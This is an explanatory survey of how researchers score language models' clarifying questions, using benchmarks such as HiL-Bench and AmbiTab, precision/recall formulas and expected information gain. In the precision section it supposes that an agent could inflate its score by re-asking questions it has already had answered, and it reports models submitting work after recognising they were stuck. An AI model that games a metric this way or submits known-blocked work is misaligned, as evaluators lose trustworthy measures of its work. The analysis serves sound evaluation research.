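# How to measure whether a language model's clarifying questions are good and well aimed

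## What makes a clarifying question good, and why it is hard to score

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user, before or during a task, to learn what the user wants. Models need to ask because people leave things out of their requests and because ordinary words can have several meanings. Someone who walks into a room full of jackets and asks "What size is that jacket?" will usually hear "Which one?" in reply. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) opens with this example and points out that language models tend to pick a jacket and answer.

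A model must decide whether to ask a clarifying question and, if so, what to ask. Researchers have treated these as separate decisions for years. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes ClariQ, a competition on clarifying questions in search that made each decision its own task. In one task, a system read a request and scored from 1 to 4 how much it needed clarifying. In the other, the system took a request that needed clarifying and picked the most suitable question from a large bank. The model in *CLAIM* (2026) also separates the decisions, first choosing whether to answer or ask and then, if it asks, which type of missing information to ask about.

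Deciding when to ask and asking a useful question are skills that can fail almost separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives some evidence. The researchers trained a model with a reward made of several parts, then removed some of them. Without a bonus for the decision to ask, the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous requests, and its answers after clarification got no better. Without the part that measured how much information a question brought in, the model still told ambiguous requests from clear ones about as well as before, but its answers after clarification got worse. The two skills weren't fully separate, since dropping the bonus also roughly doubled the failure rate among the questions the model did ask, mostly because it answered its own question or merely restated the request.

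Models have trouble deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that they often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, yet answer it directly. But a model that asks readily can still ask the wrong thing, and the discussion from here on is about what to ask.

Whether a model should ask a question depends on which question it would ask. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. Suppose two jackets remain. A guess is right half the time, so it scores 0 on average. A question that separates the jackets leads to a sure answer, for a total of 0.9. If both jackets are the same brand, asking about the brand still leaves the model guessing, so it averages −0.1, which is worse than guessing without asking.

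### Interpretations, ambiguities and targeting

Before anyone can score a question, they need a description of what is unclear. Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, give a formal one. They work on requests to databases, but nothing in the definition depends on that. Their ambiguous task has five parts:

- a specification *x*, which is the request as the user wrote it;
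- a set Θ of interpretations of *x*, each with a probability;
- a finite set of ambiguities;
- a resolution map ρ, which takes an interpretation θ and an ambiguity α and returns ρ(θ, α), the text that settles α under θ;
- a verifier *V*, which takes an interpretation and a proposed solution and returns 1 if the solution is correct under that interpretation and 0 if it is not.

An interpretation is one complete reading of a request, specific enough to determine what counts as a correct result. An ambiguity is a point on which interpretations differ, including any detail the user left out. The user has one interpretation in mind, but the model has no direct access to it.

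One of their examples is the request "list the top earners". It leaves open what counts as earnings and how many people to list. To have something to calculate with, suppose that "earnings" means salary with probability 0.9 and salary plus bonus with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the list should hold 5 names or 10, with probability 0.5 each, and that the two points are independent. (These options and probabilities are invented for illustration.) Two ambiguities with two options each give four interpretations:

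| What counts as earnings | Names on the list | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 5 | 0.45 |
| Salary | 10 | 0.45 |
| Salary plus bonus | 5 | 0.05 |
| Salary plus bonus | 10 | 0.05 |

Some methods score a clarifying question by counting the ambiguities it covers, while others weigh the interpretations it rules out, and the two kinds of score can disagree. The number of interpretations grows much faster than the number of ambiguities. Ten independent ambiguities with two options each would give 1,024 interpretations.

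Here are four questions that a model might put to this user:

- "Do you mean salary alone, or salary plus bonus?"
- "Do you want five people or ten?"
- "Could you clarify?"
- "Which font should the list use?"

All four questions are grammatical and polite, and a user could reply to any of them. They differ in targeting, which is whether a question addresses an ambiguity that is still open and affects the result. The font is open, since the user never mentioned one, but no choice of font changes who belongs on the list. In the formal terms above, the verifier returns the same verdict whatever the font, so the font isn't one of the task's ambiguities. The number of names affects the result, but if the user had written "I only have room for five" two messages earlier, it would no longer be open, and asking about it would waste a turn. Even the earnings question would be unnecessary if nobody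 in the database had received a bonus, because both definitions of earnings would produce the same list.

The question "Could you clarify?" doesn't specify what is unclear, so it seems untargeted. A patient user might still reply with both missing details, and the task would then go well, but another user would reply "Clarify what?" It is not obvious how much credit the question should get for the patient user's reply.

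The questions about salary and list length (five people or ten) are both well targeted, but it is not clear which is better. Either answer about length will rule out half the probability, whereas nine times in ten the answer about salary will confirm what the model would have assumed anyway. That favors asking about length. But a wrong guess about length makes the list too long or too short, while a wrong guess on the salary question may put the wrong people on it. Someone who scores questions by the uncertainty they remove could therefore rank these two in the opposite order from someone who scores them by the harm they prevent, and neither would be mistaken.

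An outcome score also depends on how well the model does the rest of the task. An excellent question followed by a botched database query still produces a wrong list, and the score alone doesn't show which part was at fault. Ghoroghchian and colleagues split the model into an asker, which asks the questions, and a solver, which produces the result once the questions are answered. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise treats the policy for asking separately from the answering that follows it.

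### The early practice: word overlap

For years researchers mostly avoided these difficulties by counting the words that the model's question shared with one a person had written for the same situation. The formulas came from other fields: BLEU from machine translation, ROUGE from text summarisation, and METEOR from an attempt to improve BLEU. *QAScore* (Ji, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. BLEU is a precision score, based on the share of word sequences in the model's question that also occur in the human-written one. BLEU-1 uses single words, and BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both questions, with gaps allowed, and combines precision and recall based on its length. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same stem.

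The practice had some basis. *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (2016) reports that BLEU correlated strongly with human judgement of questions about pictures, and recommends it for further benchmarking. BLEU also takes little effort to compute and gives the same score every time. Majumder, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Ask what's missing and what's useful*, used BLEU-4 and METEOR to rank systems that asked about Amazon product descriptions and Ubuntu support chats. Feng, Rahmani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Asking Clarification Questions for Information Seeking on Task-Oriented Dialogues*, still reported BLEU and ROUGE, but alongside task success and human ratings.

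In the running example, suppose the reference question is about length: "How many names should the list include?" The model's question "Do you want five people or ten?" would get the same information, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU and ROUGE scores are zero. The useless question "Which font should the list use?" scores higher because three of its six words, "should the list", appear consecutively in the reference.

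Scoring a question by how many words it shares with a human-written reference can fail to separate a relevant question from one whose answer is already known. In one dialogue from Feng and colleagues, the reference is "Does your business have registration?" Their own system asked "Do you register?", which they count as correct. A rival system asked whether the user follows financial and privacy laws, although the user's profile already said so. Neither question shares a word with the reference, so word matching can't distinguish between them.

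*Zero-shot Clarifying Question Generation for Conversational Search* (Wang, Craswell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the worse of two questions has more word overlap with the reference question. A user wants information about South Africa, and the reference asks whether the user would like to see some pictures of it. One candidate is the incomplete question "would you like to take pictures of", and the other is "are you looking for pictures of South Africa". The incomplete one shares more words with the reference because it happens to begin with the same stock phrase.

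They then measured how much these phrases contributed to the scores by removing the stock openings from both candidates and references and recomputing. One baseline, in which GPT-2 completed a ready-made opening, fell from 21.3 to 7.9 on BLEU-1 (out of 100), so most of its score had come from the words it was given. Their own best system fell only from 41.8 to 38.5.

Removing the openings helps but doesn't solve the problem. In their figures, a system they trained on human-written questions scored 37.6 on ROUGE-L, against 33.9 for a crude system that added a search keyword to a stock opening. With the openings removed, the trained system's lead grew. Human annotators, however, rated only 29% of its questions as good for usefulness, against 51% for the crude system. Word overlap still carries some information, since BLEU-1 and METEOR ranked these two systems as the annotators did, and the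 annotators agreed with the automatic scores about which system was best overall. But two overlap scores can rank the same pair of systems differently, and the scores alone don't show which ranking is right.

Metrics that compare a text with a reference mostly perform worse on neighbouring tasks. For replies in open-ended conversation, *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) reports very weak correlation, if any, between BLEU-4 and human judgement. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports correlations with human judgement of −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.32 for METEOR, where 1 would be perfect agreement and −1 perfect disagreement. These figures apply to clarifying questions only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair because in both tasks many different texts would be acceptable and the reference is only one of them.

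Ji and colleagues argue that collecting more reference questions costs nearly as much as building a new dataset, and that nobody could write down every acceptable question anyway. The number of references also affects the score. Majumder and colleagues' best system reached a BLEU-4 of 18.6 on the Amazon data, which has about six human questions per product, and 10.0 on the Ubuntu data, which has one per dialogue. They attribute the generally lower Ubuntu scores to the single reference. The human questions are also flawed, since shoppers don't always read the whole description before they ask. When annotators judged whether each Amazon question asked for something the description lacked, the human-written ones averaged 0.89 out of 1, no better than the best system's.

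The most fundamental problem, which no number of rewordings would fix, is that a good question scores badly when it asks about something different from the reference. If the person who wrote the reference had asked about earnings instead of length, "Do you want five people or ten?" would still be well aimed but would score close to zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own evaluation, which measures whether a system asks about one given subtopic, not whether its question is worth asking.

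Researchers moved away from word overlap gradually. *Augmenting Ad-Hoc IR Dataset for Interactive Conversational Search* (2023) combines METEOR with a vote by human annotators and a similarity score based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Embeddings reduce the penalty for rewording, but the similarity score still compares each question with one that somebody chose. In 2020, Aliannejadi and colleagues had already scored questions by their effect on search results instead. They added the question and the user's answer to the original request, ran the search again, and checked how the retrieved documents changed.

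Most evaluations now use four kinds of measure. The first checks the question against a list of ambiguities that the benchmark's makers recorded for the task in advance. The second measures how much information the answer provides, either by how far it narrows the possible interpretations or by how much it improves what the model does next. The third is more direct: the model finishes the task using the answer, and the result is checked for correctness. In the fourth, people, or language models in their place, rate the question for qualities such as relevance and usefulness.

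## Matching questions to a list of known ambiguities

The most direct way to check whether a question is well aimed is to know beforehand what is unclear. Benchmark makers usually start with a task that has a complete specification and a known correct result, then remove some of its details or make them vague. They record each gap, and the detail that would fill it, in a reference list. The model sees only the altered task and may ask questions while working on it. A matcher, usually another language model, decides which entry on the list each question addresses, if any. When a question matches an entry, a simulated user (a program that answers in place of a person) gives the model the recorded detail.

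Suppose a benchmark asks a model to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, and its makers have deleted the original definition of a quick stop as one under 25 seconds. If the model asks "How short does a stop have to be?", the question matches the missing definition, and the model receives the 25-second cutoff. "Should I include practice sessions?" matches nothing unless the makers also listed that ambiguity.

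Two numbers summarise how the model did:

- question precision = questions that match a listed ambiguity ÷ all questions asked
- ambiguity recall = listed ambiguities that some question addressed ÷ all listed ambiguities

Either number is easy to push up alone. A model that asks one safe question and stops can reach 100% precision, and a model that asks about everything it can think of will have high recall. Benchmarks therefore often combine them in a harmonic mean, known as F1:

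F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. With 90% precision and 10% recall, the ordinary average is 50% but F1 is 18%.

### HiL-Bench and its Ask-F1 score

The pit stops (though not the 25 seconds) come from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data and evaluation company Scale AI. The researchers used this method to build 300 tasks. Half are programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real issues in large codebases. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases that a model must turn into SQL queries. Annotators put three to five gaps, which the researchers call blockers, into each task, for a total of 1,131.

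About 42% of the blockers are missing details, like the pit-stop threshold. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", a region that users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that lists schools in southern California.

A blocker had to meet seven criteria, a few of which are important for interpreting the scores. A wrong guess about the blocker had to ruin the result, and the blocker had to have one exact resolution. The model had to be unable to guess that resolution or find it anywhere in the files, and resolving one blocker could not reveal the resolution of another. The researchers then tested the tasks. Reference models could solve at most 5% of them without any way to ask questions, and at least one model had to come close to 90% when every blocker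 was resolved in advance.

Most blockers don't show up in the request. To find them, the model has to start working, look through the code or the database, and notice that something it needs is missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read only the task descriptions of the SQL problems, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

The model asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which runs on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that the researchers froze to keep the matching consistent over time. Llama compares each question with a description of each blocker and sample phrasings. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the recorded resolution. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question too broad to isolate a gap counts as irrelevant, and one that touches several blockers gets credit for at most one. On human-labelled questions, the matcher reached 97% precision and 91%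 recall.

Trinh and colleagues call their F1 score Ask-F1, and they illustrate it with an agent that asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers. The agent finds four of the five, so its recall is 80%. But only four of its 50 questions matched a blocker, so its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80), or 14.5%.

Here are the results for the four models in the main experiment. A model solves a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

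| Model | Domain | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
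| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The paper isn't quite consistent about these numbers. Its text puts the best results with asking at 38% on SQL and 12% on programming, where the table has 39.3% and 9.4%. The table is the better guide, because a larger leaderboard in the same paper agrees with it. (The abstract gives no pass rates. The range of 4–24% in the introduction is for both domains combined, so it doesn't conflict with either.)

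The drop from the third column to the fourth is very large, partly because a model fails a task if it misses a single blocker. A model that finds each of four blockers independently with probability 0.61 will find all four in only about 14% of attempts.

Precision and recall together show that the models fail in different ways. The two GPT models rarely ask questions, but more than half of those they do ask are relevant. Gemini finds most of the SQL blockers, but it asks 6.6 questions per task, and nearly two thirds of them don't address a blocker. Claude has the best balance of precision and recall on SQL. It asks about as often on programming tasks, but only a quarter of its questions there address a blocker.

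Trinh and colleagues go further and argue that each model family has a stable way of failing, based on more than 3,600 failed attempts that a judge model sorted into categories. The evidence is fairly good for the GPT models. On SQL, 76–88% of their reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs, and giving them a tool for asking questions barely changed the pattern. The evidence is weaker for the claim that Claude notices its uncertainty but doesn't act on it. That claim relies on 20 failed attempts of one class, in 45% of which Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Claude had no tool for asking in those attempts. With the tool, the figure was 40%, also of 20 attempts.

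Newer models also make the family portraits look less stable. The paper's larger leaderboard adds six models to the original four:

| Model | SQL: solved | SQL: recall | SQL: precision | Programming: solved | Programming: recall | Programming: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 52% | 69% | 32% | 55% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 63% | 43% | 15% | 35% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 43% | 65% | 0% | 14% | 55% |
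| GLM-5.1 | 33% | 55% | 21% | 9% | 27% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 9% | 22% | 22% | 7% | 35% | 17% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 14% | 22% | 41% | 1% | 2% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 had more than double the recall of GPT-5.4 in both domains, so asking too few questions was not a fixed trait of the GPT family. Its recall on programming is above 50%, although the paper's text still says no model exceeds that level. Its combined Ask-F1 is 53%, the highest of the ten models.

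A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always go with more solved tasks. On SQL, GPT-5.5 has an Ask-F1 of 59% against 51% for Claude Opus 4.7, yet Claude solves 39% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 27%. Claude's lower precision lowers its Ask-F1 but can't make a task fail, whereas a missed blocker can. The harmonic mean gives precision and recall equal weight, which reflects a judgment that a shortfall in either is equally bad. Someone who would rather answer three unnecessary questions than get one wrong result should give recall more weight.

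Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the company's public leaderboard, has a similar case. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solve about 20% of all tasks, but their Ask-F1 scores are 30% and 43%. GLM finds nearly as many blockers as Gemini with much lower precision, so it must ask more questions (roughly seven per task, against fewer than five for Gemini). Scale Labs' explanation is that GLM asks fewer questions and makes better use of the answers, and the first part of that can't be right. The leaderboard also gives error margins of about five percentage points, and its top four models share first place.

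These scores also depend on the software around the model. The main experiments ran every model in the same open-source framework, SWE-Agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents instead. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of the tasks without added instructions. When told that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15% with its best instructions. One instruction that helped Claude Code told it not to rely on answers implied by the codebase. This suits HiL-Bench, whose rules ensure that the codebase never contains the answer, but in an ordinary project it would make the agent ask about things it could look up.

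### Three definitions of precision

Recall means roughly the same thing in most benchmarks, but precision does not. HiL-Bench's formula counts a question if it is relevant to at least one blocker, even if the model has already asked about that blocker. AmbiTab, a benchmark of ambiguous database requests by Ghoroghchian and colleagues, is stricter and counts a question only if it earns credit for an ambiguity that no earlier question had covered. Its precision is the share of such questions in each conversation, averaged over the conversations in which the model asked any questions.

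Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, count decisions instead of questions. Their tasks ask a model to write a data-analysis program, and their reference list contains the decisions built into a correct program, such as how to break ties. Their precision is the number of reference decisions the model's questions cover, divided by the number of all decisions those questions cover. They add up both counts over many tasks before dividing, and include only tasks that the model got wrong even after receiving answers to its questions.

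An invented example shows how much these rules can differ. The request is again "list the top earners", and the reference list has three ambiguities: what counts as earnings, how many names to list, and whether to include people who have left the company. A forgetful model asks six questions.

| Question | Listed ambiguity | Counts in HiL-Bench's formula | Counts in AmbiTab's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
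| Do you want five people or ten? | Number of names | Yes | Yes |
| How many names should I list? | Number of names | Yes | No |
| So that's ten names, correct? | Number of names | Yes | No |
| Do you mean salary alone, or salary plus bonus? | Earnings | Yes | Yes |
| Should bonuses count as earnings? | Earnings | Yes | No |
| Do you want job titles next to the names? | None | No | No |

HiL-Bench's formula gives a precision of 5/6, or 83%, and AmbiTab's gives 2/6, or 33%. For Hu and colleagues, the six questions cover three decisions (number of names, earnings and job titles), and two of these are on the list of known ambiguities, so precision is 67%. That 67% enters their results only if the model gets the answer wrong by including someone who left last year. If nobody has left, the model gets the answer right by luck and the conversation is excluded. Recall is two out of three under all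 three rules, so F1 for the same six questions is 74%, 44% or 67%.

Precision also depends on the averaging method. Suppose a model asks one question on an easy task, and it matches a listed ambiguity. On a harder task the model asks nine questions, and only one matches. The average of the two precisions is 56%, but the pooled precision is two out of ten, or 20%.

HiL-Bench's formula counts repeated questions as relevant, so an agent can still raise its score by asking masses of questions, which Trinh and colleagues chose Ask-F1 to prevent. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with 50 questions and five blockers, finds four blockers and spends its other 46 questions asking about them again in new words. Its precision is 100% and its Ask-F1 is 89%. If those 46 questions had been irrelevant, its Ask-F1 would have been 14.5%.

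The models in the main experiment don't seem to have benefited from this. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per SQL task and 54.3% of them were relevant, which makes about 2.4 relevant questions. Its recall was 61.2% and tasks had an average of 3.99 blockers, so it resolved about 2.4 blockers per task. The two figures also agree almost exactly for the other three models, in both domains. So either these models hardly ever asked again about a blocker they had already resolved, or the scoring code ignores repeats even though the formula counts them.

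A model trained directly on the formula might well learn to exploit the loophole. Trinh and colleagues used a different reward to train a model to ask better questions. It added 0.3 for a question that matched a blocker and deducted 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or asked again about a resolved blocker.

The restriction to failed tasks is harder to correct for. Hu and colleagues leave out tasks where the model asks exactly the right questions and then succeeds. A model that improves may therefore be scored only on its hardest failures, which could lower its recall. Of the four models they studied closely, the one that solved the most tasks had the lowest recall, though other causes are possible. Hu and colleagues say that these figures don't generalise to all inputs.

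Other benchmarks use their own definitions. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) counts checkpoints in a search task rather than questions. Of the checkpoints where the agent asked anything, it measures the share where the agent asked the right question. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone, separates details that only the user knows from details that the assistant could infer from the user's history. A question about a missing detail can therefore be unnecessary if the assistant should have inferred the answer. By default, the assistants reach a precision of 60% to 77%, but a recall of at most 44.3% on the details only the user knows. Adding an explicit clarification phase can make them ask many more questions, which raises recall and lowers precision.

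Precision is 84% in Hu and colleagues' pooled results, 54% for Claude on HiL-Bench's SQL tasks, and 28% for an untrained model on AmbiTab. These figures have different units and different samples, so their order doesn't show which model asks better questions. A fair comparison needs the same tasks and the same formula, or transcripts from which someone can recompute precision.

### QuestBench and AskBench

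When people record gaps by hand, they can disagree about which questions are right. Li, Kim and Wang avoided this in QuestBench (2025) by using problems in which one missing fact is enough to reach the answer. They treat a problem as a set of variables and constraints, leave out the value of a variable, and check which value would make the answer computable. The right question asks for that value.

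In an invented problem of this kind, a shop sold 12 hats, all at the same price, and 5 scarves, and the model must work out how much money the hats brought in. The prices of a hat and a scarf are both missing, but only the hat's price leads to the answer, so the right question is "How much does a hat cost?" No annotator has to judge which question is right, and no matcher has to interpret the model's wording, because the model chooses from a set of possible questions. Besides school mathematics, QuestBench has logic and planning problems, on which the models of early 2025 chose correctly only 40–50% of the time. They often chose wrongly on problems that they could solve when nothing was missing.

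This certainty is possible because everything that could affect the answer is among the problem's variables, and one question is enough. Someone who asks for a list of top earners hasn't supplied a complete set of variables, and may not have thought about some of them. QuestBench measures whether a model can work out which fact a conclusion depends on. A model also needs that ability to clarify ordinary requests, but for those it also has to come up with the candidate questions itself.

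AskBench, by Zhao and colleagues (2026), is closer to ordinary conversation. It turns existing pairs of questions and answers into dialogues and attaches a set of checkpoints to each. In one part of the benchmark, the checkpoints are details missing from the user's question. In the other, they are false claims in the question, which the model should notice and correct. A judge model plays the user and checks which checkpoints the assistant has covered. The share covered is a form of recall, and Ghoroghchian and colleagues describe it as related to their own measure. The second part extends the method to problems that are not quite ambiguity, because a question may leave nothing out and still contain a false claim that the assistant should raise before answering.

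### What the list leaves out

A reference list contains only the ambiguities its makers thought of, and an incomplete list favors models that ask few questions. In the invented example above, all three formulas count the question about job titles as an error, though a user might well welcome it. A model that fails to ask about an unlisted ambiguity isn't penalized, because recall covers only the listed ones.

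HiL-Bench's checks partly guard against incomplete lists. If important gaps were missing from its lists, models would still fail after receiving every recorded resolution. With that information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the SQL tasks, so unlisted gaps can't have stopped it on more than about 9% of them. It solved 69.1% of the programming tasks, but the pass rate doesn't show whether the remaining failures came from unlisted gaps or from the difficulty of the programming.

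Even a perfect pass rate would show only that the models' own guesses on unlisted points satisfied the benchmark's tests. A person with different wishes could have rejected the same work, so the rejected questions may still have been good ones. HiL-Bench also excludes some sensible questions on purpose. Its criteria rule out blockers that an experienced developer could guess, such as a limit of three retries or the usual port number. A model that asks "How many times should it retry?" is therefore told that its question is irrelevant, although many developers would ask a colleague that.

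Rejecting reasonable questions because they aren't on the list could change the scores a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per programming task, and the matcher rejected about 3.5 of them. Trinh and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected questions a real developer would have welcomed. If half were reasonable, Claude's share of reasonable questions would be 63% instead of 26%. That would put it above GPT-5.3-Codex's 56.5%, unless some of Codex's rejected questions were reasonable too. Half is a guess, but the published figures don't rule it out. The validation of the matcher doesn't show how many were reasonable either, because the annotators judged whether a question addressed a listed blocker, not whether it was worth asking.

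Work by Hu and colleagues suggests that lists drawn up in advance miss some ambiguities. They argue that existing classifications, which start from familiar gaps such as an ambiguous column name, leave out choices like how many results to return or how to handle ties. So they built their own categories from the differences between models' programs and correct ones. Of 2,730 differences, 14% concerned the form of the result, including its length and order, and another 6% boundary cases such as missing values. In both groups, the request usually contained no clue to the correct program's choice.

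But their list is also limited, because it comes from the reference program that the benchmark supplies for each task, and that program settles every choice in one way. If the program's author ignored ties, a question about ties may match nothing on the list. If the author made an arbitrary choice, the list includes that choice as something the user wanted and the model should have asked about. Hu and colleagues accept this and describe their categories as a checklist for one benchmark, not a general account of ambiguity.

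A benchmark can at least keep the list from determining which questions get answered. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), an agent questions a simulated customer about a business request before building what the customer needs. The simulated customer has the complete business information but is not given the list of requirements that the evaluators will check, so it can answer a sensible question that nobody anticipated. HiL-Bench's tool would label such a question irrelevant. Judges then decide, for each requirement on the list, whether answering at least one of the agent's questions would reveal it.

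This measures recall, so unlisted questions don't lower the score, even if they are pointless. The agent has up to 30 rounds and no separate limit on the number of questions. To penalise only the pointless questions, someone has to judge the unlisted ones on their merits. Without that judgement, precision against a reference list is best read as a lower bound on the share of questions worth asking, assuming that the matcher's positive matches are right and that the model didn't repeat itself.

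## Expected information gain over interpretations

Expected information gain scores a question by how much its answer should narrow down what the user might mean. Because it doesn't compare questions with a reference list, it can credit good ones that the list's makers didn't think of. It requires a set of possible interpretations, a probability for each, and a prediction of how the user would reply under each one. The score is calculated before the user replies, so a model can also use it to choose between questions.

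### From entropy to information gain

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an interpretation θ has probability p(θ), learning that it is the right one brings log₂(1/p(θ)) bits of information. That is 0 bits if it was already certain, 1 bit if its probability was one half, and 2 bits if it was one quarter. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the interpretations:

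H(Θ) = Σ p(θ) × log₂(1/p(θ))

For the request "list the top earners", two interpretations each have probability 0.45 and two each have probability 0.05. Learning that a specific one of the likely interpretations is correct gives 1.15 bits, and learning that a specific one of the unlikely ones is correct gives 4.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 1.15 + 0.1 × 4.32, or about 1.47 bits. Since the two ambiguities are independent, 1 bit of this is about the length of the list and 0.47 bits are about the meaning of "earnings".

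The expected information gain of a question *q* is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the reply:

EIG(q) = H(Θ) − Σ p(a | q) × H(Θ | q, a)

The sum runs over the possible replies *a*. If the model asks "Do you want five people or ten?", either reply settles the length and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about earnings, so the gain is 1 bit. If it asks whether bonuses count, either reply leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the length, so the gain is 0.47 bits.

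In this form, someone has to recompute the probabilities of all the interpretations after every possible reply. A second form avoids that. The joint uncertainty about the intent and the reply is the same whichever of the two comes first:

H(Θ) + H(A | Θ, q) = H(A | q) + H(Θ | A, q)

Here *A* is the reply, and the terms with Θ or *A* after the bar are averages over its values. Rearranging gives

EIG(q) = H(A | q) − Σ p(θ) × H(A | q, θ)

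H(A | q) measures how hard the reply is to predict. The sum measures how hard it would be to predict if the model already knew what the user wanted. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the user's intent.

The second form shows what is wrong with the two weaker questions from the running example. Suppose users, when asked about the font, say Arial half the time and Times the other half, whatever list they want. Their reply is as hard to predict as the reply about length, but knowing their intent doesn't make it easier to predict, so the information gain is zero.

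"Could you clarify?" can draw even more varied replies. Suppose the user says "Clarify what?", "The people who earn the most" or "It's for a report", each with probability 0.3 under every interpretation, and states the length of the list with probability 0.1. (These probabilities are invented too.)

| Question | Entropy of the reply | Entropy if the intent were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
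| Do you want five people or ten? | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Do you mean salary alone, or salary plus bonus? | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Could you clarify? | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Which font should the list use? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The vague question has the least predictable reply of the four, but it gains only a tenth of a bit because most of the variation in replies is unrelated to the user's intent. The gain would rise to the full 1.47 bits if the user always replied with both missing details. If users gave both details more than about 68% of the time, "Could you clarify?" would score higher than the question about length. An accurate score for a vague question therefore depends largely on predicting correctly how users will reply.

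The ranking of the two good questions is more stable, but it takes no account of what a wrong guess would cost.

### Estimating the gain

Nobody gives a model a table of interpretations and probabilities for a real request. An estimate usually takes four steps:

1. Produce a set of interpretations, either by listing the entries in a database or by sampling from a language model.
2. Give each interpretation a weight.
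3. Write some candidate questions and predict the reply to each one under every interpretation.
4. Compute the gain of each question from the weights and the predicted replies.

Suppose a model samples 20 equally weighted interpretations, and each one implies a definite yes or no answer to a clarifying question. A question that splits them 10 to 10 has an expected information gain of 1 bit. An 18 to 2 split gives 0.47 bits, and a question with the same answer under all 20 gives none.

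*CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied an early version of this method with language models to searches for half-remembered books. Each book in a database counted as an interpretation, and a search model supplied the weights. A small language model then answered every candidate question for every candidate book. This can take a lot of computation. With 20 questions and all 1,877 books in the database, choosing a single question would require 37,540 predicted answers.

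Chi and colleagues used expected information gain as a baseline for choosing questions in a book search. After nine questions to a simulated user, the right book ranked first in 49% of searches, compared with 42% when questions were picked at random from the candidates. Their own system, which they trained on questions that had moved the true book up the ranking, reached 59%. They point out that once a few books hold most of the probability, the formula favors questions that separate just those few, and successive questions become very similar.

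They also found that errors build up when a system keeps explicit probabilities and updates them after each reply. If the system misreads one answer, the right book can lose most of its probability and may never regain it. With random questions, this method put the right book first only 27% of the time. The 42% came from a system that summarised the whole conversation into a new search query after each reply.

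In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) do not use the database. Their model samples possible solutions to the task as the interpretations. It then writes five candidate questions, predicts the answer to each under every sampled solution, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They argue that models are better at producing solutions than at judging questions, so using sampled solutions to choose questions should lead to better ones.

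They simplify the calculation by giving all solutions equal weight and assuming that each solution has exactly one true answer to any question. The second assumption makes the reply fully predictable once the intent is known, so the second term of the formula is zero and the gain is the entropy of the predicted answers. This assumption is reasonable for "Is it a mammal?" but not for vague questions. In the table above, it would give "Could you clarify?" 2 bits, the highest score of the four questions.

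Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on a version of Twenty Questions with 15 hidden animals and ten questions per game. At each turn, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far. GPT-3.5-turbo found the right animal sooner when questions were chosen by expected information gain than when it wrote a single question or picked the best of five by its own judgment. The advantage was much smaller with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model. Both models are old, and the trend suggests that current ones might benefit less.

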